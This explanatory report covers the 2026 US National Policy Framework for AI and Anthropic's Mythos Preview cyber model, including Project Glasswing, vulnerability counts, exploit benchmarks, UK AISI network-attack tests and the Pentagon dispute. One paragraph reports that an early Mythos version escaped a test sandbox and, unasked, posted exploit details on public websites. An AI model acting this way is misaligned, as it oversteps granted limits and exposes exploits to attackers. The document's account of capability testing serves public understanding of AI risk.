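# Anthropic's Mythos announcement and the White House's light-touch AI framework of 2026

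## What did the March 2026 framework recommend, and why is it called light-touch?

On March 20, 2026, the Trump administration sent Congress the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (the "March framework"), a four-page list of recommendations. The administration wanted a single national standard that would place few burdens on artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and it opposed creating a new agency to regulate them. Eighteen days later, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations. People in government and industry then argued over whether a "light-touch" policy was adequate for such models. A light-touch policy relies on existing law, existing agencies and industry standards instead of new rules or approvals.

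Mythos Preview was a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Executive orders and legislative recommendations, two kinds of presidential document, both matter for how Washington has dealt with such models. An executive order is a written directive from the President, usually to federal agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, a guide from Congress's research staff, it has the force of law only where the President acts on a power granted by the Constitution or Congress. A legislative recommendation is a request that Congress pass a law, and it has no legal force.

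Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which is called preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) explains that Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, and that courts can also find that a federal law does so by implication.

### From Biden's order to the framework

President Trump inherited a reporting duty for the largest AI models when he took office in 2025. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make developers report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model (White House, 2023). The tests covered subjects including "the discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of associated exploits". Until the department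 set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. This part of the order did not require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later he signed the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which directed officials to find agency actions taken under the Biden order that might obstruct American AI dominance and to suspend, revise or rescind them. It also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come "to talk about AI opportunity" and not AI safety, and the administration then renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center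 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* recounts.

The White House released the action plan on July 23, 2025, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy, reproduces much of its text. The plan's opening pages are about removing "onerous regulation". The White House wrote that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", and it proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules while leaving states free to pass "prudent laws". Near the end, it warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, listing cyberattacks first, and recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier systems for such risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". By January 2026, the House Science Committee (2026) described CAISI as testing the most advanced American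 and foreign models. The administration had therefore raised concerns about AI and hacking, and had an office to investigate them, well before Mythos, but the plan's recommendation did not require developers to take part.

After Congress had failed at least twice to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, Trump signed the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on December 11, 2025. This executive order made it federal policy to seek a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". Trump directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of the most onerous ones within 90 days. He also told Commerce to deny some broadband money to the states on that list. Section 8 of the order commissioned the March framework by directing two White House advisers to draft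 a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal policy that would preempt conflicting state laws. The recommendation was not to preempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or the states' own use of AI.

### The seven parts

The March framework is not legally binding. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes in *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* that it is neither a regulation nor an executive order and contains no instructions to federal agencies. It also contains no draft bill. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, who prepared the framework with the AI and crypto adviser David Sacks, told Fox News that the White House wanted a law "this year. As fast as we can." In *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine rated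 the likelihood of early adoption as "remote", given the unsettled conflicts and the election year.

The 27 recommendations fall into seven parts. Part I, on children, is the longest and contains the most direct requests for new rules on companies. The White House asked Congress to require AI services that minors are likely to use to check ages, "such as parental attestation", and to include features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It also asked Congress to affirm that existing child privacy protections apply to AI, including limits on using children's data to train models. But it asked Congress to avoid vague content standards and "open-ended liability". The White House did not define "child", so it is unclear whether the rules would stop at 13, as in current federal privacy law, or at 18.

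Part II, on communities, recommends that Congress ensure new data centers do not raise household electricity bills, speed up federal permits so that developers can generate power on site, strengthen law enforcement against AI-enabled scams, and help small businesses adopt AI. Protecting household bills would be difficult because state commissions usually regulate household rates, and Davis Wright Tremaine noted that a federal guarantee might itself require some preemption. Part II also contains the framework's only recommendation on frontier models.

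In Part III, on copyright, the White House said it believes that training AI models on copyrighted material is lawful, but asked Congress to leave the question to the courts. It also suggested that Congress consider letting rights holders bargain collectively with AI companies without antitrust liability, and creating a federal framework against unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. A trade group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI welcomed the copyright language.

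Part IV, on free speech, recommends that Congress stop the federal government "from coercing technology providers, including AI providers, to ban, compel, or alter content" for partisan or ideological ends, and give Americans a way to seek redress when agencies try. This would restrain the government without restricting companies, and CSET saw it as a possible attempt to constrain later administrations. The recommendation covers only coercion over what an AI system may tell people, so it would not obviously apply to an official who pressed a company to hold back a model because it could break into computers.

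In Part V, on innovation, the White House asked for regulatory sandboxes, meaning supervised trials under relaxed rules, and for federal datasets in a form that developers can train on. It also advised against creating a new regulator. In Part VI, on workers, it asked for AI training through "non-regulatory methods", federal study of how AI changes the tasks people do at work, and support for land-grant universities. Part VII is about preemption.

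### No new regulator

The framework earned its light-touch reputation largely by recommending that "Congress should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". A rulemaking body is an agency that can issue binding regulations. Instead of creating one, the White House wanted Congress to support AI applications in each sector "through existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise and through industry-led standards". For example, the Food and Drug Administration would deal with AI in medicine, and the Securities and Exchange Commission with AI in finance.

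The press began calling the framework "light-touch" within hours of its release. The White House did not use that phrase in the framework, where the nearest equivalent is "minimally burdensome". Kim and O'Brien (2026) reported the release for the Associated Press in *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, and ESG Dive applied the label specifically to the framework's preference for existing agencies and industry standards. CSET also refers to the administration's "stated light-touch approach".

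There are practical arguments for working through existing agencies. A banking regulator already understands lending, and industry can revise a technical standard faster than an agency can finish a rulemaking. But Davis Wright Tremaine warned that dealing with many sector regulators might complicate a company's work more than dealing with one AI agency would. A bigger difficulty is that a frontier model isn't confined to one sector. The same system can draft a contract, answer a medical question and search code for security flaws, so a regulator with authority over one industry sees only some of its uses, and no one is clearly responsible for the model itself.

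Read literally, the recommendation would still let Congress give an existing agency new duties over frontier models, and none of the 27 recommendations forbids this outright. But the White House did not ask for such duties, and a "minimally burdensome" standard would allow few of them.

### Preemption, and what states would keep

The White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", so that companies would face one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones". It did not define an undue burden or name any state law. *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, suggested that the Colorado AI Act was a likely target, since Trump's December order had singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination".

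States would keep a good deal:

- their general laws, as applied to AI developers and users, including laws to protect children, prevent fraud and protect consumers;
- zoning, including decisions on where data centers and other AI infrastructure may go;
- rules for the state's own use of AI, whether in procurement or in services such as policing and public education.

In Part I, the White House also recommended that states remain free to enforce general child protection laws, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, even when AI generated the material. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called the proposed preemption "modest" compared with the administration's earlier positions.

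How modest it would be in practice depends on three limits the White House wanted Congress to place on the states. One is that states should not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. A bank may lawfully turn down a loan application, and a business may lawfully answer customers' questions. The lawyers could not tell from the text whether, under this limit, states could still regulate automated loan decisions or require a chatbot to disclose that it is not human, as California does.

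The framework also says states should not penalize developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". This is hard to reconcile with the promise to leave consumer protection alone, because state product liability law often holds manufacturers responsible for harm from foreseeable misuse. Davis Wright Tremaine gave the example of a car whose brakes fail above the speed limit, where the manufacturer could not escape a claim by pointing out that speeding is illegal. On a plain reading of the White House's wording, a state could not penalize an AI developer for a criminal's use of its model to break into a company's network, even if the developer could have foreseen it.

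The limit that most directly affects frontier models is that states should not regulate AI development at all. The White House wrote that development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" and matters for foreign policy and national security. This is the only one of the three limits that comes with a reason, and the reason is fair. A company may train a model in one state and sell access to it in all fifty, and no state government runs foreign policy. California and New York had already passed laws on frontier AI in 2025. Whether those laws would survive depends on whether a duty to be open about safety practices counts as regulating "development", which the White House also left undefined.

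CSET reasoned that if the subject is too important for the states, it would seem to belong to the federal government, but pointed out that the White House had not indicated when or how Congress should address it. Its analysts suspected that the administration would prefer Congress to ban state rules without writing federal ones.

### One recommendation on frontier models

Part II covers frontier models in a single sentence. It recommends that Congress ensure that the "appropriate agencies within the national security enterprise" have "sufficient technical capacity to understand frontier AI model capabilities" and any related national security considerations. It also calls for plans "to mitigate potential concerns, including through consultation with frontier AI model developers". The wording leaves some doubt about who would draw up these plans. It seems most naturally to mean the agencies,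 but Fox News took it to mean Congress.

Under this recommendation, Congress could pay for specialist staff and computing power, and agencies could test models that developers chose to share, as CAISI already did. Agencies could also plan for a model with dangerous capabilities before one arrived. Davis Wright Tremaine expected the recommendation to be "entirely uncontroversial", probably because it places no requirements on companies. Developers would not have to submit models for testing, tell the government that a powerful model existed, or get approval before release. The White House also proposed no control over who gets access to a model, and the recommendation does not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or any other specific danger.

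The March framework says less about cyber risk than earlier policies did. Biden's order had made developers report their test results on software vulnerabilities, and even the 2025 action plan named CAISI as the lead agency and cyber risk as a subject for evaluation. But the action plan was addressed mainly to agencies, which could carry on with it whatever Congress did. The framework's brevity is therefore weak evidence that the administration had lost interest in the risk, and better evidence that it saw no need for a law about it.

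### Is "deregulatory" a fair label?

Much of the coverage treated the framework as deregulation. The Washington Examiner's *White House unveils new framework to guide Congress on AI policy*, for instance, reported objectives that "encourage Congress to champion deregulation". On March 24, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026) called this framing incomplete, because five of the framework's seven parts call for new federal action on child safety, AI-enabled fraud, intellectual property licensing, workforce training and energy infrastructure.

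The count is a little high, since fraud and energy both belong to Part II, although the sandboxes and datasets of Part V could make up the difference. More importantly, federal action is broader than regulation. Grants to small businesses and job training are federal action, but they restrict no one. The clearest new duties for AI companies are the age checks and safety features for minors, and perhaps the protection for household electricity bills. These are requests for regulation, which make it hard to describe the framework as purely deregulatory. The White House called for "strong Federal leadership" in its press release of the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026).

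Politics may partly explain the mix of recommendations. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told Kim and O'Brien that he saw "an attempt to build a larger tent" by offering something to lawmakers worried about chatbots and children or about power bills. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, was not persuaded and complained that the plan lacked "strong accountability for AI companies".

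"Deregulatory" fits the framework's treatment of state law, and it fits the treatment of frontier development best. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called this the framework's "narrow but consequential" core. By its account, the administration would stop the states from regulating the training of the most capable models while keeping the federal government from filling the gap. This slightly overstates the federal limit, since the framework rules out a new agency but doesn't mention existing ones. The practical result would be much the same, however, because no existing sector regulator is responsible for general-purpose models. Industry standards would remain, but companies can drop them when they like. In late March, the Center listed help with bioweapons, "autonomous cyber offense" and models that their makers cannot control among the risks that would fall into the gap,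 and described them as "still hypothetical".

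## What did Anthropic announce on April 7, and how strong is the evidence?

On March 26, two days after the NYU Stern Center's analysis, Fortune magazine reported that Anthropic had left drafts of blog posts about Claude Mythos, an unreleased model with serious hacking abilities, in a public database. Anthropic then acknowledged to the magazine that it was testing the model and said it posed significant cybersecurity risks. Axios reported that the company had also been privately warning government officials that month.

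Anthropic published its formal announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), on April 7. The company wrote that Mythos Preview could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It did not plan to release the model publicly, but it hoped to offer models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It intended to test those safeguards first on a less capable model.

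A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working attack that uses it. Anthropic worried most about exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by its researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), reports that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into exploits and combine those into complete attacks, and that this was one of the main reasons for restricting access. An incident during testing also troubled the company. According to the system card, the long technical document that Anthropic published with the model, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) and message the researcher in charge. The model did so, and then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on obscure but public websites.

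Bloomberg News reported that a few users of a private chat channel gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, even though Anthropic had restricted access to it.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing gives selected organizations access to Anthropic's Mythos models for defensive security work. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar capabilities soon, and it wanted the makers of widely used software to find and fix flaws in it first. The launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud division, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the networking and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, also took part. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software got access for work on their own code and on open-source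 code.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the work and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After using up the credits, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they fed into the model and $125 for every million it produced. The company promised a public report within 90 days. It monitored for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because it had vetted the users and because defenders often need to do the same things as attackers.

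By June, the program had added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). On October 6, Anthropic announced that existing members would move into a broader program with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

### Thousands of vulnerabilities

Anthropic's main claim was that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, so no fix exists yet. Anthropic said the model had found nearly all of the vulnerabilities without human steering, and it rated many of them critical.

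In April, outsiders could check very little of this. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's security researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, and that describing the rest would be irresponsible. For some of the undescribed flaws, they published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let readers confirm later that a document has not changed since April.

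The flaws Carlini and colleagues did describe varied in seriousness. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control. Years of automated testing had missed a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, but the researchers did not consider it critical and thought it would be hard to exploit. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and yielded several dozen other findings.

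The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws was partly an extrapolation from 198 of the model's reports, which contractors had reviewed. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The ratings held up less well in a larger sample. In a May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be genuine, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical.

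Maintainers gave lower ratings still. About five months after the launch, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Of the findings rated by both, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories and the maintainers put 51.3%. Maintainers usually know best whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, but they may also be inclined to play down flaws in their own work. On these figures, probably between half and two-thirds of the flaws that the model rated as serious were serious.

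Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also doubted that nine in ten findings were genuine. He cited the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl: of five findings from Mythos, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. That is a tiny sample from one heavily examined project. According to Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by November 2, or 94.2%. Anthropic hired those firms, the total covers all Claude models, and a finding counts as valid even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it. Even so, the claim that Anthropic's models could find thousands of real flaws has held up better than the severity ratings.

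### Few fixes

Most of the flaws remained unfixed for months. The table gives the figures for Anthropic's open-source scanning, which included some findings by other Claude models from the start.

| When | Candidate flaws | Reported to maintainers | Known to be fixed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May to early June | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | Anthropic; Cloud Security Alliance |
| About five months after launch | 26,153 | about 2,550 | 202 | Garrity |
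| November 2 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | Anthropic |

Garrity's figure of 0.8% fixed, which became a common criticism of the project, is correct, but it is a share of all candidates, and Anthropic had reported fewer than one in ten of those to maintainers. About 12% of the reported flaws had a known fix by November, which is still low.

Anthropic said that people had become the bottleneck. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, write a report and design a fix, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Several told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down. The company also noted in May that much of its usual 90-day disclosure window remained.

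In June, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, called the lack of patches "weird" and Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem". Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted 27 fixed findings in the ledger in June, although the company had referred to 88 published advisories. When he checked again later, the dashboard listed 421 fixes and the ledger 202. These discrepancies are a reason to treat the exact totals with caution. The low rate of fixes suggests that flaws were being found faster than they were repaired, and is poor evidence that they were imaginary. Slow repair leaves users exposed for longer if attackers get similar tools.

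Anthropic reported that by May 22 its roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. This is Anthropic's largest number and the hardest to check. One partner, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 as high or critical. Anthropic did not publish a breakdown for the other partners or explain who had rated their flaws, so the total may be inflated in the same way as the open-source ratings. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June that tests with Mythos had also found flaws in government systems, though outsiders can check even less of that evidence.

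### Mozilla's 271 fixes

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provided the best public evidence that Mythos Preview could find flaws, because its own engineers had to confirm and fix each one. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's April announcement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified by an early version of Mythos Preview. Firefox 148 had included 22 security fixes from earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

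In May, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reported that 180 of the 271 flaws were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in total in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Its public advisories do not list 271 separate entries because Mozilla groups flaws that it discovers internally. Three grouped entries for Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs, some of which were found with other models and methods.

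Mozilla's engineers generally don't build exploits to test a flaw, so a high rating does not mean they had a working attack. An attacker usually needs to combine several flaws to get through the browser's layers of protection. The logs also recorded many failed attempts by the models to get past defenses Mozilla had added earlier.

Mozilla attributed the jump from 22 to 271 bugs to both more capable models and much better techniques for using them, and did not separate their effects. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. But a team could now find many more such bugs in a few weeks. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes, which helps explain why Mozilla could keep up when many volunteer projects could not.

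### From flaws to attacks

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws as well as find them. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, the model succeeded in all ten attempts at each of the 35 challenges that Anthropic ran. The company concluded that the test was now too easy to be informative. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software from a short description, Anthropic reported a score of 0.83 over 1,507 tasks, compared with 0.67 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several popular benchmarks in Anthropic's tests, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

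Carlini and colleagues put more weight on new flaws because known ones may appear in a model's training data. They ran several models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failure each could cause on a five-step scale, where the fifth step is complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten fully patched targets.

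The most disputed result comes from a test on Firefox. Anthropic gave its models a set of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and that Mozilla had since fixed, and asked them to build working exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts (72%). Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The test used only the part of the browser that runs web pages' code and left out the sandbox and other defenses, so a success did not amount to breaking into a real user's browser.

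Critics seized on the system card's disclosure that almost every successful attempt relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed them, success became much rarer, and critics put the rate of full success at under 5%. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview still led without the two bugs, although Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better without them than with them. Some critics misread this as Sonnet 4.6 beating Mythos Preview. Overall, Mythos Preview could exploit four different bugs, whereas Opus 4.6 could exploit one, and not reliably. The 181 successes therefore show that Mythos Preview could exploit two bugs very consistently, rather than carry out 181 different attacks. The more modest comparison of four bugs with one is a better guide to how far it had advanced.

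### The UK tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that the model had a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. These tasks test single skills, so AISI also used a simulated corporate network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to do this.

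Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and it did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The results were still improving when the model reached the limit on how much text it could process, and AISI expected a higher limit to help.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no human defenders and few defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to finish a second simulation built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the simulation did not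 properly test its skills on the industrial part.

A month later, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished the corporate network simulation in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten, ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported. No model had completed the industrial simulation before.

AISI's results are probably the most useful for judging the risk, because AISI is independent of Anthropic and tested whole attacks instead of single flaws. The results give more reason to worry about poorly protected businesses than to fear that the model could break into anything. Similarly, outside testers quoted in the system card reported that an early version of the model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

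### Could smaller models do the same?

If cheap models could do what Mythos Preview did, withholding it would achieve little. Fort tested this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, using some of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. The best known, in the operating system FreeBSD, let a stranger take complete control of a machine over a network. Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models the relevant code and some background on what it did. All eight spotted the flaw, including the smallest, which cost 11 cents per million tokens.

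The result is narrower than people often made it sound. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that weighs the sceptics' arguments, notes that finding the right few lines in a huge body of code is much of the work, and Fort's team had already done that. The models also struggled to recognize safe code. When Fort showed six of them the repaired version, three times each, only one correctly called it safe every time. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, only one of the eight models worked out the full problem.

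Fort's company, AISLE, builds a rival system for finding flaws, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that the system around a model matters more than the model. Its follow-up, *System Over Model*, answered part of the objection. It reported that small models had repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw in tests that used an automated search of the codebase instead of hand-picked code. The flaw was already public by then, but AISLE also reported new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed.

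Fort acknowledged, however, that the first experiments did not show small models discovering the flaw and turning it into an attack on their own, and that Mythos Preview stood out in the more inventive parts of building exploits. Withholding the model therefore probably did less to keep flaws hidden than to keep unskilled people from obtaining working attacks. Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

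### A short lead

Anthropic had not specifically trained Mythos Preview to hack. Its researchers attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work unaided. Every leading developer was pursuing the same improvements, so rivals were likely to develop similar hacking abilities whether or not they set out to. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had roughly matched the original Mythos Preview by early May, but the newer version of Mythos Preview was ahead again in AISI's May tests.

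Anthropic also soon surpassed its April model. On June 9 it released Mythos 5, which it restricted, and Fable 5, a public version of the same model with stronger safeguards. So the public could use a model of this class two months after Anthropic had judged one too dangerous to release, though when Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request as risky, the request went to a less capable model. New versions of both followed in September and November. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, the November release, was better at finding vulnerabilities and less prone to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests.

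By autumn, the number of known flaws was rising far beyond Glasswing's own count. Microsoft's monthly security release had averaged about 100 vulnerability advisories before June. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Those totals don't show which tools found the flaws, but AI-assisted searching is the obvious explanation for a fourteenfold rise within months. Security experts told Alspach (2026), for *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management*, that companies had begun to change how they handle vulnerabilities. Progress was uneven, though, and many could still take weeks or months to install an available fix.

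## How did Mythos change the debate in April and May?

On April 7, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and other banks to the Treasury at short notice. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the financial system as a whole and had nothing to do with the administration's earlier clashes with Anthropic.

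Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, confirmed the meeting on Fox News. He also told the network on April 10 that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision, and no law required it. Three weeks after the White House had asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" standard, Hassett was already talking about a company's release date as something the government had a say in, though he may just have been reassuring viewers.

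### Officials seek access

The government also wanted to use the model. On April 14, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, emailed Cabinet departments under the subject line "Mythos Model Access". He wrote that his office was working with AI companies and the intelligence agencies on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies", according to the Miami Herald's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Before the announcement, Anthropic had briefed senior officials on the model's offensive and defensive abilities. These officials included staff at CAISI and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks.

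The White House budget office, where Barbaccia works, played the email down. On April 17, a spokesperson said the office was "not giving access to anything to agencies" and had no policy change under way, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'* (2026). This was compatible with the email, in which Barbaccia had promised his colleagues only more information "in the coming weeks".

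Also on April 17, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Some accounts give April 16, but AP's *White House Chief of Staff Meets with Anthropic CEO* (2026) and other reports from that day date it to Friday the 17th. Bessent joined them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The White House called the conversation "productive and constructive" and said it had covered "the balance between advancing innovation and ensuring safety". When reporters asked President Trump about the meeting, he replied, "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026).

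One administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and said it was succeeding. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* reported that by May 1, agencies had begun testing Mythos. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, was using it to look for flaws in Microsoft products, according to *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a Platformer column by the technology journalist Casey Newton. At the same time, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access.

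### The "supply chain risk" dispute

These approaches were awkward because the government had tried to cut all ties with Anthropic less than six weeks before the announcement. A "supply chain risk" designation is meant to protect the military from suppliers that might tamper with what they sell. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic said the government had historically reserved the label for US adversaries and had never before publicly applied it to an American company.

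Anthropic's quarrel with the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) was about contract terms. In fall 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and let the military use its Claude models "for all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. Its terms for the military already allowed offensive cyber operations.

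On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with the company. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command".

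Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Lin (2026) temporarily blocked the government-wide ban on March 26. In Washington, DC, an appeals court was considering a separate designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. On April 8, the day after the Mythos announcement, it declined to suspend that designation, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). As a result, Anthropic could not sign new defense contracts, but civilian agencies could keep working with it.

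Newton called the administration's position "nonsensical", since one group of officials was removing Anthropic's models while another was trying to spread them. That is a little harsh on the civilian agencies, because the court had put their ban on hold. Scanning code for flaws is also different from depending on a vendor during military operations, which was the Pentagon's stated concern. But the government was defending the label by arguing that it could not trust the company, which is hard to reconcile with seeking the company's most powerful product for sensitive work. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that at a hearing on May 19, the government's lawyer spoke of an "increasingly hostile posture" and the prospect of new restrictions.

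On August 27, Judge Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She cited the continuing talks about Mythos as inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". But *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the Washington court upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform some national security work.

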